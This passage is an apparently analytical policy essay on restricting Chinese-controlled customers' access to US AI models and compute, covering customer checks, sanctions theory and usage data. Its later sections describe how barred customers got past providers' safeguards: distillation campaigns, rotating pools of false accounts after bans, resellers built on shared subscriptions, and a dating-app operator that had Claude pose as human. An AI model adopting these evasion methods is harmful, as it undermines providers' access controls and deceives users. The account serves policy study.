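Several proposals focus on what sellers know about their customers. An early one, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), recommends that the US government require companies that supply computing power for AI to check who their customers are. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, supports a similar requirement and cites Shenzhen University, which used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. Reuters found this in Chinese procurement documents.

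Customer checks have their own coordination problem. Suppose one cloud host asks every applicant for a shareholder register while its competitors ask only for an email address. The strict host will lose some Chinese-controlled customers, as it intends, but also some honest customers who dislike paperwork. If all hosts must ask the same questions, the honest customers have no reason to leave.

Anthropic has asked for government action on both kinds of access. Its co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee in June 2025 that the success of targeted export controls would depend on whether the government could close the loopholes that Chinese entities had exploited, including weak enforcement. Clark (2025) was speaking mainly about chips, but Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028* (2026), also covers models. It claims that Chinese developers stay close to US ones by evading restrictions on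 computing power and gaining illicit access to US models. Anthropic wants policymakers to restrict access to models, clarify in law that distillation attacks are illegal, and make it easier for US developers to share technical information with one another and the government.

Anthropic estimates that closing both routes could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months. In July 2026, Chhabra put the actual lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. By those figures, distillation has cut the US lead by about half. The figures come from Anthropic, which would benefit from the rule it is asking for because it would lose fewer customers by refusing them if its rivals had to refuse them too.

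Two bills on distillation would coordinate sellers in different ways. One, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, could put companies that distill US models on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organizations that face special license requirements. A listing applies to every US exporter, while an account ban binds only the company that imposes it. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports the bill because banned users keep opening new accounts, but concedes that a listed company could also keep opening them.

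A milder bipartisan bill would produce federal guidance on distillation and bring companies together to discuss cyber defense. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors said staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for US companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Guidance would have the same limit as the developers' own information sharing. It could help developers detect false accounts, but they could still serve openly Chinese-controlled customers without a penalty.

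### Weakest links and voluntary cooperation

Lawler's phrase is also the name of an idea in the economics of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists usually assume that contributions to a public good add up, so one person's shortfall matters only a little. In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer considered other ways that contributions can combine. If each household on a low island builds one stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to that paper, gives the formula for such cases as X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount of the good that everyone gets and xᵢ is the contribution of person i. In a "best-shot" case, only the largest contribution counts.

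Refusals by sellers combine much as the sea wall does, since the follower's cost depends on the seller that is easiest to buy from. But the theory supports compulsion less than the slogan suggests. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in experiments with people. They confirmed its prediction that free riding (enjoying a public good without contributing to it) is least common when the weakest link decides the result and most common in the best-shot case. On the island, I have a reason to contribute because if my neighbors have all built their walls three meters high and I stop at two, I flood my own house along with theirs.

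A developer that goes on selling also loses some security, but it takes over its competitors' customers, while the lazy householder saves only the cost of the bricks. In the example of A and B, that extra business is worth 60. Without it, A would get 110 by serving while B refused, and 130 by joining the refusal. Both serving and both refusing would then be stable outcomes, and the developers would need confidence in each other more than a penalty. Public commitments that outsiders can check might be enough, provided the developers could make them without breaking antitrust law.

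The more sellers there are, the less likely they are to all refuse voluntarily. If each seller independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, three sellers will all refuse about 73 percent of the time, but ten will all refuse only about 35 percent of the time. The case for a binding rule is therefore stronger for resellers and small cloud hosts than for the three leading US developers. But a rule is also harder to enforce against hundreds of small companies, some of them abroad.

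### Research on sanctions

Governments face a similar problem when they impose economic sanctions, because a country that loses one trading partner can turn to another. In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, Bapat and Morgan (2009) used a newer data set on threatened and imposed sanctions and found that, as one might expect, multilateral sanctions, which several countries impose together, succeeded more often than unilateral ones. They note that repeated studies of an older, widely used data set had found the opposite. Their results also supported a theory in which the better approach depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an international institution is involved.

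People disagree partly because they define success differently. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, argue that sanctions by many countries can do more economic damage than one country's sanctions, because they have a larger effect on the prices at which the target trades, but often achieve less politically. Economic damage is the more useful measure for AI access. Anthropic wants its ownership test to keep Claude from Chinese-controlled companies and doesn't expect it to change Chinese government policy. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether those companies can buy a substitute.

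Drezner (2000) helps explain why cooperation between countries often disappoints. Countries must first bargain over what each will do, then enforce the agreement when some are tempted to trade again. A US law would ease both problems among US sellers, because Congress can set the terms and courts can fine companies that break them. The problems return when the US needs other countries to join, because no court can fine a government for letting its companies sell.

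The US faced this problem early in the Cold War. A history by the consulting firm International Business-Government Counsellors describes how the Export Control Act of 1949 let the president restrict nearly all trade with communist countries. US officials recognized that the controls would not work on goods the Soviet Union could freely buy elsewhere, so they held talks with allies about common controls. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to cut off US aid to countries that did not cooperate. In terms of the payoff table, the act added a penalty for serving the customer, and the penalty fell on governments.

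### The foreign availability test

US export law still takes this problem into account. The statement of policy in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) describes multilateral controls as "most effective". It says that controls imposed by the US alone are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources, and it limits such controls to protecting specific US security and foreign policy interests.

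A company can turn this general principle into a formal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* apply to items that the US controls for national security reasons. An exporter whose license application BIS has denied can submit evidence that the customer's country can get an equivalent item anyway. The exporter has to show four things:

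- The country can actually obtain the item, because it produces the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- The supply is large enough to make the US control ineffective.
- The item is of comparable quality, judged by features such as its function and performance.

The Secretary of Commerce normally decides within four months of the start of the assessment. If the exporter succeeds, the government must lift the control or approve the license, unless it has a foreign policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the result on national security grounds. A president who overrides the result must negotiate with the governments of the countries where the item is available. Few companies seem likely to try. According to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Info on Foreign Goods for Export Tweaks*, the government said in a 2026 notice that it expected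 two submissions, each taking 255 hours to prepare.

It is uncertain whether use of a hosted AI model is an item that the US can control in this way, so the test is only a comparison here. The second criterion excludes sales by other US companies, so Anthropic could not have cited OpenAI's sales in Singapore as proof of foreign availability. That exclusion makes sense in a licensing system because a license requirement already binds every US seller, and only foreign supply can undercut it. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic faces competition from both US and foreign sellers.

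Moonshot's model Kimi K3 shows how the test might apply to AI. Just Security reports that Moonshot released it on July 16, 2026, and that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable US models. On July 27, Moonshot published the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own or rented computers. China clearly has access to it, and Moonshot is outside US jurisdiction. Supply is limited only by the number of chips available to run copies. An exporter would have more trouble showing comparable quality, because a model can do well on benchmarks and still be worse than Claude at the task a customer wants it for.

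The regulation also invites exporters to say how far the foreign item is based on US technology. That would be contentious for Kimi K3, because US officials alleged that Moonshot had illegally used Anthropic's output. If they are right, earlier access to Claude helped create a substitute that now makes refusing access less effective. A US rule could make the next such model harder to build, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

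Downloadable models give the follower another route. Suppose the Chinese developer in the first example could start from one and match the new coding ability for $25 million. If every US seller refused, the developer's cost would rise to $25 million instead of $80 million, and the last seller's refusal would add $7 million instead of $62 million. A foreign company selling a comparable model online would have the same effect. These routes help less with a capability that only the newest US models have, so a binding rule would have its largest effect soon after a US developer makes an advance, and the effect would shrink as foreign models caught up.

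### When one refusal matters

The coordination argument is strongest when several sellers offer nearly the same thing. If a rival's model is much weaker, the follower has to do more of the work itself. In the first example, the rival's route might then cost $50 million instead of $12 million. The leading developer still couldn't force the follower to pay $50 million by closing only its own accounts, because the host and the reseller might both still supply its model. It would also need contracts requiring the host to refuse the follower, and it would have to find and cut off the reseller. Doing both would raise the follower's cost from $10 million to $50 million without help from the rival or the government.

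A leading developer's power to act alone complicates the case for a rule binding every seller. The US government would probably care most about the leading models, so it might get much of the same effect more easily by requiring only the developer in the lead to supervise its resellers. But that requirement would be less effective once a second developer caught up, and Congress or BIS could hardly rewrite it each time the ranking changed.

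Refusal can also benefit the company that refuses in ways the payoff table leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good staff and competitors copy those practices to avoid losing people. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and that other companies became more interested in the practice when candidates told them this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence.

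In the example of A and B, a private reward for refusing has the same effect as a penalty for serving. A reward worth more than 90 would lead a developer to refuse regardless of what its rival did. One worth between 40 and 90 would be enough only if the rival refused too. It is hard to say whether Anthropic's China policy earns a reward that large, because Amodei's account concerns responsible practices in general and gives no figures for recruits who came because of the ownership test. OpenAI and Google kept serving the subsidiaries that Anthropic excluded, so any reward they expected from copying the policy was too small to change their minds. Amodei does not rely on such rewards alone. In the same essay, he calls commercial pressure toward a race to the bottom "very real" and proposes legislation on AI safety.

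## The view that neither kind of restriction is worth its cost

Sceptics doubt that anyone should turn Chinese-controlled customers away, whether by company policy or by law. Some think restrictions fail because the customer finds a substitute, so the US gains no security. Others accept that restrictions can deprive a Chinese company of something useful but think the harm to the US and its allies outweighs the benefit. Proof that refused customers suffer would answer the first objection but not the second.

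### Demand for Chinese models

A company in Hangzhou that is refused a US model can buy a Chinese one from Alibaba or Moonshot. The sale pays for research, and the customer's complaints help the developer improve. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to better models and then to more adoption. Luong attributes the adoption to low prices and the open release of weights. Sceptics add that US refusals strengthen the loop by sending Chinese developers more customers.

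A small risk of losing access to US models may lead buyers outside China to switch to Chinese ones, even if nobody means to exclude them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank in Jakarta gains $100,000 a year by using a US model instead of a Chinese one that it could run on its own computers. If it suddenly lost the US model, rebuilding its software would cost $2 million. The Chinese model is then the better choice if the bank thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 5 percent a year, because 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000.

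Many sceptics cite June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who expected companies and governments to explore French, Canadian and Chinese models. *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the model-testing platform Arena, as saying that "restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also criticized the timing. Within days, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a new open model and said that frontier intelligence should not "be subject to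 withdrawal by a handful of rules".

But the June order covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic's ownership test gives a Japanese bank no reason to expect a cutoff. Triolo tied his prediction to uncertainty about how the US government would judge new models. A narrow rule with published criteria would reduce that uncertainty, though some of the fear might remain. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think tank's commentary on an earlier and much broader US export rule, warned that countries that had tolerated controls on China might now expect the same treatment.

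The Chinese government was promoting local and open technology long before US developers began refusing customers. It also discourages imports of Nvidia's chips, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Many Chinese companies might therefore have chosen a Chinese model anyway. Chinese commentators often attribute the growth of Chinese models to causes other than US restrictions. In Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), industry analyst Xiang Ligang credited openness and low prices for growth that came despite the restrictions.

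Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a backlash among programmers by counting how often users of the code-sharing site GitHub copied language-model projects around four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the group they associated with China and by 0.012 in the US group. But they sorted users by the hour of the day and counted 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese, so the Chinese group may include many Indians and Europeans. The result fits a backlash against chip controls, but all four events concerned chips or industrial policy, so the study doesn't test what happens when a developer refuses model access.

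### Use of Chinese models in 2026

Estimates of how widely people use Chinese models vary because they count different things. OpenRouter, a platform where developers buy access to many companies' models, counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its October figures appear in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 open models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The RAND study *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) estimated visits to chatbot websites from 135 countries.

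| What the source counts | Period | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Chu) | October 5–11, 2026 | 86.74 trillion | 18.97 trillion |
| Total downloads from Hugging Face (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Visits to chatbot websites (Wang and Siler-Evans) | August 2025 | At most about 7% | About 93% |

None of these counts is a clean measure of use outside China. The totals from Chu and from Lambert and Brand sort models by where the developer is based and don't separate foreign users from Chinese ones. Automated software can also download the same model many times. Chu gives a worldwide total of 172 trillion tokens, about 66 trillion of which are assigned to neither China nor the US. If all of those belonged to US models, the two countries' totals would be almost equal. Web visits, by contrast, undercount use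 because they miss anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out.

Consumers still mostly choose US products. Counterpoint Research ranked Meta, OpenAI and Google as the top three by monthly users in April 2026. Chinese models do better with developers who care about price because their software uses huge numbers of tokens. Even among these developers, token counts overstate how much business US companies have lost. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending.

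The timing gives little reason to think that access restrictions caused the growth. Chinese models overtook US ones in total downloads in late July 2025, over a month before Anthropic adopted its ownership test. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models have taken more than 30 percent of OpenRouter's traffic every week since February 8, 2026, up from an average of 11 percent the year before. Chu's October figures marked their 24th straight week ahead of US models, a lead that began around the end of April. The June shutdown can't have started either trend, though it may have added to them.

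Price explains much more of the Chinese models' gains than the restrictions do. Sinolytics, a consultancy that studies China, found that a million tokens of output cost $0.28 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, about 89 times as much. It also linked a jump of roughly 150 percent in weekly token use to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia. The US startup Lindy, which no US seller had refused, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and said the change saved millions. Gains for Chinese models also don't always mean fewer US sales. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that use of both open and closed models grew after DeepSeek's breakthrough.

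The best evidence for an effect comes from places where US services are restricted or hard to get. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates from anonymized data on Microsoft products that DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 was 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Adoption was low in North America and Europe. This suggests that people use what they can get. But DeepSeek's chatbot was also free, and Huawei helped promote it in Africa, where use was two to four times higher than in other regions. Microsoft's figures concern restrictions on whole countries, so they can't isolate the effect of an ownership test.

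Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* quotes Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music startup, who called the June episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. His reaction shows that a cutoff can change a customer's thinking, but the usage totals don't show how many customers reacted the same way or bought a Chinese model as a result.

### The burden of checking everyone

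A seller can't reliably exclude Chinese-owned customers without identifying its other customers too. This was a common complaint about the Commerce Department's proposed customer identification rule of 2024, which drew nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, argued that cloud hosts would have to check Americans too, since a foreign customer could claim to be American. Hosts would then have to store addresses, payment details and ownership records that criminals could steal. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also called the plan a threat to free speech online. People living under repressive governments have particular reason to avoid giving their names.

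The coalition also disputed the government's cost estimate. Commerce expected each host to check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year at $39 each, for an annual cost of $3,900 to $39,000. The coalition cited a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 per review, which would bring each host's annual cost to between $50,000 and $4.5 million. Banks probably investigate more than a cloud host would need to, so the real cost may lie between the two estimates.

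Setting up the system is a separate expense. One coalition member estimated that it would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. A $1 million cost comes to $2,000 per customer for a host with 500 customers, but $1 per customer for a host with a million. A rule meant to stop Chinese companies from finding a lenient host could therefore drive small hosts out of business and leave Amazon, Microsoft and Google with more of the market.

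Many of the same groups expected the checks to fail. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) argued that the most sophisticated attackers are the most likely to pass as Americans, and that higher costs for US hosts would help Huawei and Alibaba compete abroad. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the department to consider the findings of a presidential advisory committee, which had concluded in 2023 that checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse of US infrastructure.

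These comments mostly concerned hackers, who can do damage with one cheap server. The White House considered identity checks crucial for disrupting them, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power, so an AI rule can exempt small customers, as the November 2026 rule does with its threshold. Some objectors wanted a narrower rule rather than no rule. A joint letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) suggested limiting the proposal's AI reporting duty to countries of concern. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, supported customer identification and advised the government to work with hosts to keep it effective and affordable.

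A threshold is less useful for model access. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges each, a volume that an ordinary business could easily reach. Anthropic could miss accounts like these if it checked only its largest customers, and the privacy objection would apply in full to checking everyone.

### Ownership as a sign of harm

Sceptics also object that a shareholder's nationality is weak evidence of what a company will do with a model. They expect most excluded customers to be ordinary businesses, like the freight-software company Lantern. Location rules can be just as crude. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) describes how two American banks, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, stopped their Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's models after reading the company's terms strictly.

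Whether a crude test is worth using depends on how much harm it prevents. Let p be the chance that a customer is dangerous, H the harm a dangerous customer would do, and m the share of that harm the seller could prevent by monitoring the account. Let d be the share of the remaining harm that refusal prevents, which is low if the customer can easily get a substitute. Then:

Average benefit of refusing a customer = p × H × (1 − m) × d

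Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 percent of customers are dangerous, monitoring would stop half the harm, and losing an average customer costs the United States $50,000 in revenue and other benefits.

| Harm from a dangerous customer (H) | Share that refusal prevents (d) | Benefit per refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | $0 | The restriction fails |
| $10 million | 0.4 | $20,000 | It works but costs too much |
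| $100 million | 0.4 | $200,000 | It is worth its cost |

A rule binding every seller would raise d but might not change a sceptic's mind. If d rose to 0.9 in the middle row, the benefit would be $45,000, still less than the cost. Supporters of refusal would dispute the other numbers. The legal pressure that worries Anthropic would make p higher than a company's business suggests, and m may be low because monitoring can't catch what a parent company does with the finished software.

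A seller could instead refuse customers based on what they do. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups supported proposed US export controls on foreign military, security and intelligence users, and asked BIS to extend some of the controls to more countries (Human Rights Watch 2024). Groups that care about privacy and civil liberties can therefore support restrictions that target the users most likely to cause harm. Such restrictions would spare Lantern, but the seller would have to identify the final user, who may be hidden behind a reseller.

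### Keeping Chinese customers on US services

If Chinese companies keep using US services, US developers earn the revenue that Anthropic gave up, and the US may also gain influence. A survey of cloud policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) records the argument that cloud companies can better influence a major customer's conduct on human rights if the law lets them do business with that customer. A customer that has built its products around Claude also has a lot to lose by breaking Anthropic's rules.

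US developers can also see what such customers do. OpenAI detected suspected copying by Alibaba-affiliated users because they were using its models. No US company would see their prompts if they ran downloaded copies of Kimi K3 on their own machines or used a Chinese developer's service, though in the second case the Chinese developer would see them.

This argument is weaker for rented chips, because cloud hosts see little of what their customers run. US law also restricts what hosts may disclose about customers without legal process, as the US-China Business Council told Commerce. Sceptics can't easily cite these limits as a reason to oppose customer checks while also claiming that renting chips to Chinese companies keeps the US informed about their research. Lawfare suggested that the 2024 proposal could have given the government a unique view of who trains advanced AI on US clouds. The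 identification rule that many sceptics oppose may therefore be the best way to learn more about Chinese customers who rent chips.

The dependence argument is also in tension with the claim that refused customers will find substitutes. If Chinese models are nearly as good, a company that uses Claude doesn't depend on it much, and Anthropic has little influence over the company. If they are much worse, refusing the company does real damage. A sceptic can reconcile the two by arguing that Chinese companies depend on US models today and that refusals will speed up the development of replacements. This is consistent, but it holds only if refusals add substantially to the push that low prices and Beijing's policies already give Chinese developers. The sceptic also has to account for the help those developers would get from distilling US models if they kept access.

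## How barred customers still get access: rival sellers, resellers and false accounts

A rule binding every US seller would largely stop customers refused by Anthropic from switching to its US rivals, since those rivals could no longer sell to them openly. It would do much less to stop them from using resellers or false accounts, because a seller can't turn away a barred customer it doesn't recognize. The value of such a rule therefore depends partly on which route gives barred customers more access.

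### Where a refused customer can buy openly

Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups can buy openly from OpenAI and Google. People inside China have to hide their location to use OpenAI's models, but many succeed. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* says Anthropic enforces its restrictions more aggressively than OpenAI. People who take the precautions that generally keep a ChatGPT account active often report that Anthropic suspended their Claude accounts without warning.

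Cloud hosts are harder to classify. Anthropic's ownership test applies to subsidiaries that buy Claude on a cloud marketplace, but some bought it there anyway. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* relays a July 2026 account of Chinese companies reaching Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. Anthropic had introduced the test ten months earlier. The test does not apply to other developers' models on the same marketplaces.

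Microsoft's continued sale of OpenAI's models through Azure in Hong Kong also weakened OpenAI's 2024 block, and it is unclear whether Microsoft still sells them there. When a developer refuses customers but its cloud host serves them, the refusal mostly changes which company those customers pay.

Much less is known about xAI, the developer of the Grok models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, lists Grok among the models that Chinese developers distilled. This shows that the developers had access to Grok, but not that xAI knowingly sold it to them.

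Apps built on several developers' models are another route. The Information reported that programmers in China could use Anthropic's and Google's models through Cursor, a coding tool, until Cursor blocked their access to both.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about evasion

Most of the published figures on evasion come from Anthropic. Its February 2026 disclosure covered more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and a far larger number to MiniMax.

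The second disclosure was a letter about Alibaba that Anthropic presented to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on June 10, before a hearing on AI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) dates the alleged extraction from April 22 to June 5, so the 28.8 million exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day.

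Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, contains the largest disclosure. It describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are each total divided by the length of its period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
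| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. This total excludes the 28.8 million from the June letter because the two periods for Alibaba overlap. The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily traffic was more than three times as high. The rise from 16 million in February could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

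Chinese companies also used Claude for purposes other than collecting training data. Alibaba used it to help build its own systems for developing models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user who had asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of a particular person, and who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military. If Anthropic is right, this user reached Claude without knowing it, even though Anthropic's ownership test is meant above all to exclude such users.

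Bans alone have achieved little because companies can switch accounts or spread their requests across many of them. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing developers were sharing the same suppliers. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account, a conspicuous volume. Moonshot's forwarded requests were far harder to notice because they averaged fewer than six per account per day across 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

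A developer can also get Claude's answers without an account. SenseTime, one of two companies for which the September report gives no total, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The other, MiniMax, set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to it. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

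### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it attributed these campaigns with high confidence. In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. For Moonshot, data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the traffic matched the company's published product plans. Security researchers normally use this kind of evidence, but Anthropic holds most of it, and outsiders can't check how many exchanges it assigned to the wrong company.

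OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February 2026, though in less detail than Anthropic. Lawfare notes that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. That is far fewer than the millions Anthropic reported, but Google's figure covers one attack, not a total. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, blamed companies based in China, and that the White House made the same accusation in an April memo.

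In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies say the companies used the US developers' own APIs, cloud hosts, services that combine many models, and resellers, and could switch automatically when one route closed.

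The advisory's details are less convincing than its main claim. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek updated its models later, so the agencies may have treated several versions as one. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, so using it required no evasion. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time. But Anthropic wrote in the same month that only one distillation case involved a model of that class, and described an attempt by Zhipu to distill Fable.

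Alibaba has rejected Anthropic's allegations, according to Carlini's *Anthropic plugs the gaps in access to Claude to stop Beijing*, although it declined to comment for another report. A denial without details does little to weaken Anthropic's account, which several companies and three agencies broadly support. The exact totals deserve more caution because Anthropic used them to ask Congress for help.

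### The resale market

The resellers that AI developers use also serve ordinary people and businesses in China. Chinese users call them transfer stations. A transfer station holds many accounts with US developers and issues its own access keys to customers.

The business grew large enough in 2026 to advertise openly. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), describes many advertisements on short-video platforms. One offered "pure-blooded" Claude at a multiplier of 0.07, apparently meaning 7 percent of the standard price. The Korean columnist 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, puts the going rate at 10 percent. He also relays reporting that six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary Beijing office building sell Chinese customers access to US models.

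Many resellers can undercut the developer because they don't pay its standard price. Some use stolen keys or cards and pay nothing. Others exploit promotional credits or monthly subscriptions, which allow a large amount of use for a flat fee. In a hypothetical example, a $200 subscription allows use that would cost $4,000 through the API. A reseller that shares it among enough customers to use it fully can charge them a tenth of the API price and still collect $400. A resident of China confirms in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* that resellers use subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT and credits from AWS and Azure. Some resellers also earn money by recording their customers' conversations and selling them to AI developers.

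If resellers charge a tenth of the standard price, a refused customer may pay less than an accepted one, whereas the earlier example of replication cost assumed that a follower would pay more through a reseller than through the developer. The refused customer also takes risks that an accepted one doesn't. Its supply can stop without warning, the reseller can read everything it sends, and the word "pure-blooded" suggests that some sellers quietly substitute a cheaper model.

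The security company Team Cymru tried to measure the market by scanning the internet for the software that most transfer stations run. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. They were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, so Anthropic could not ask a single host to shut them all down. In one cluster, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays and uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days.

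The number of customers can't be inferred from the number of servers, because a relay may serve thousands of people or only the person who set it up. Team Cymru also couldn't read the traffic's contents. Seventeen relays sent Anthropic's API 58 times as much data as they received from it, which the researchers thought could fit large-scale automated querying. Ordinary programming could produce a similar ratio, because coding tools tend to send long files and the whole conversation again at every step.

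Other evidence shows that these customers vary widely. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used resellers to get access to Claude for more than 20 dating apps, where Claude posed as human and sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

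Some of the largest Chinese companies helped their staff get access. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, the payments company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore entity. ByteDance didn't provide access, but in 2026 it began reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions.

### Identity checks

Anthropic's most direct response has been to ask suspicious customers for a government photo ID and a live picture of themselves. Signing up for Claude already required a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* describes a co-founder of a Beijing startup who lost access to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in the week after the ID checks were announced.

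Anthropic asks for identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. Because it checks only suspicious accounts, most customers avoid the intrusion that critics of customer identification rules object to. But Anthropic has to notice those signs first, so it would probably catch a reseller with hundreds of accounts before it caught an engineer at ByteDance with one.

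In July 2026 Anthropic stepped up its action against transfer stations and looked for further clues, such as the time zone of a customer's computer. A time zone is weak evidence on its own because people outside China share it and a user can change the setting in seconds.

### Hidden countermeasures

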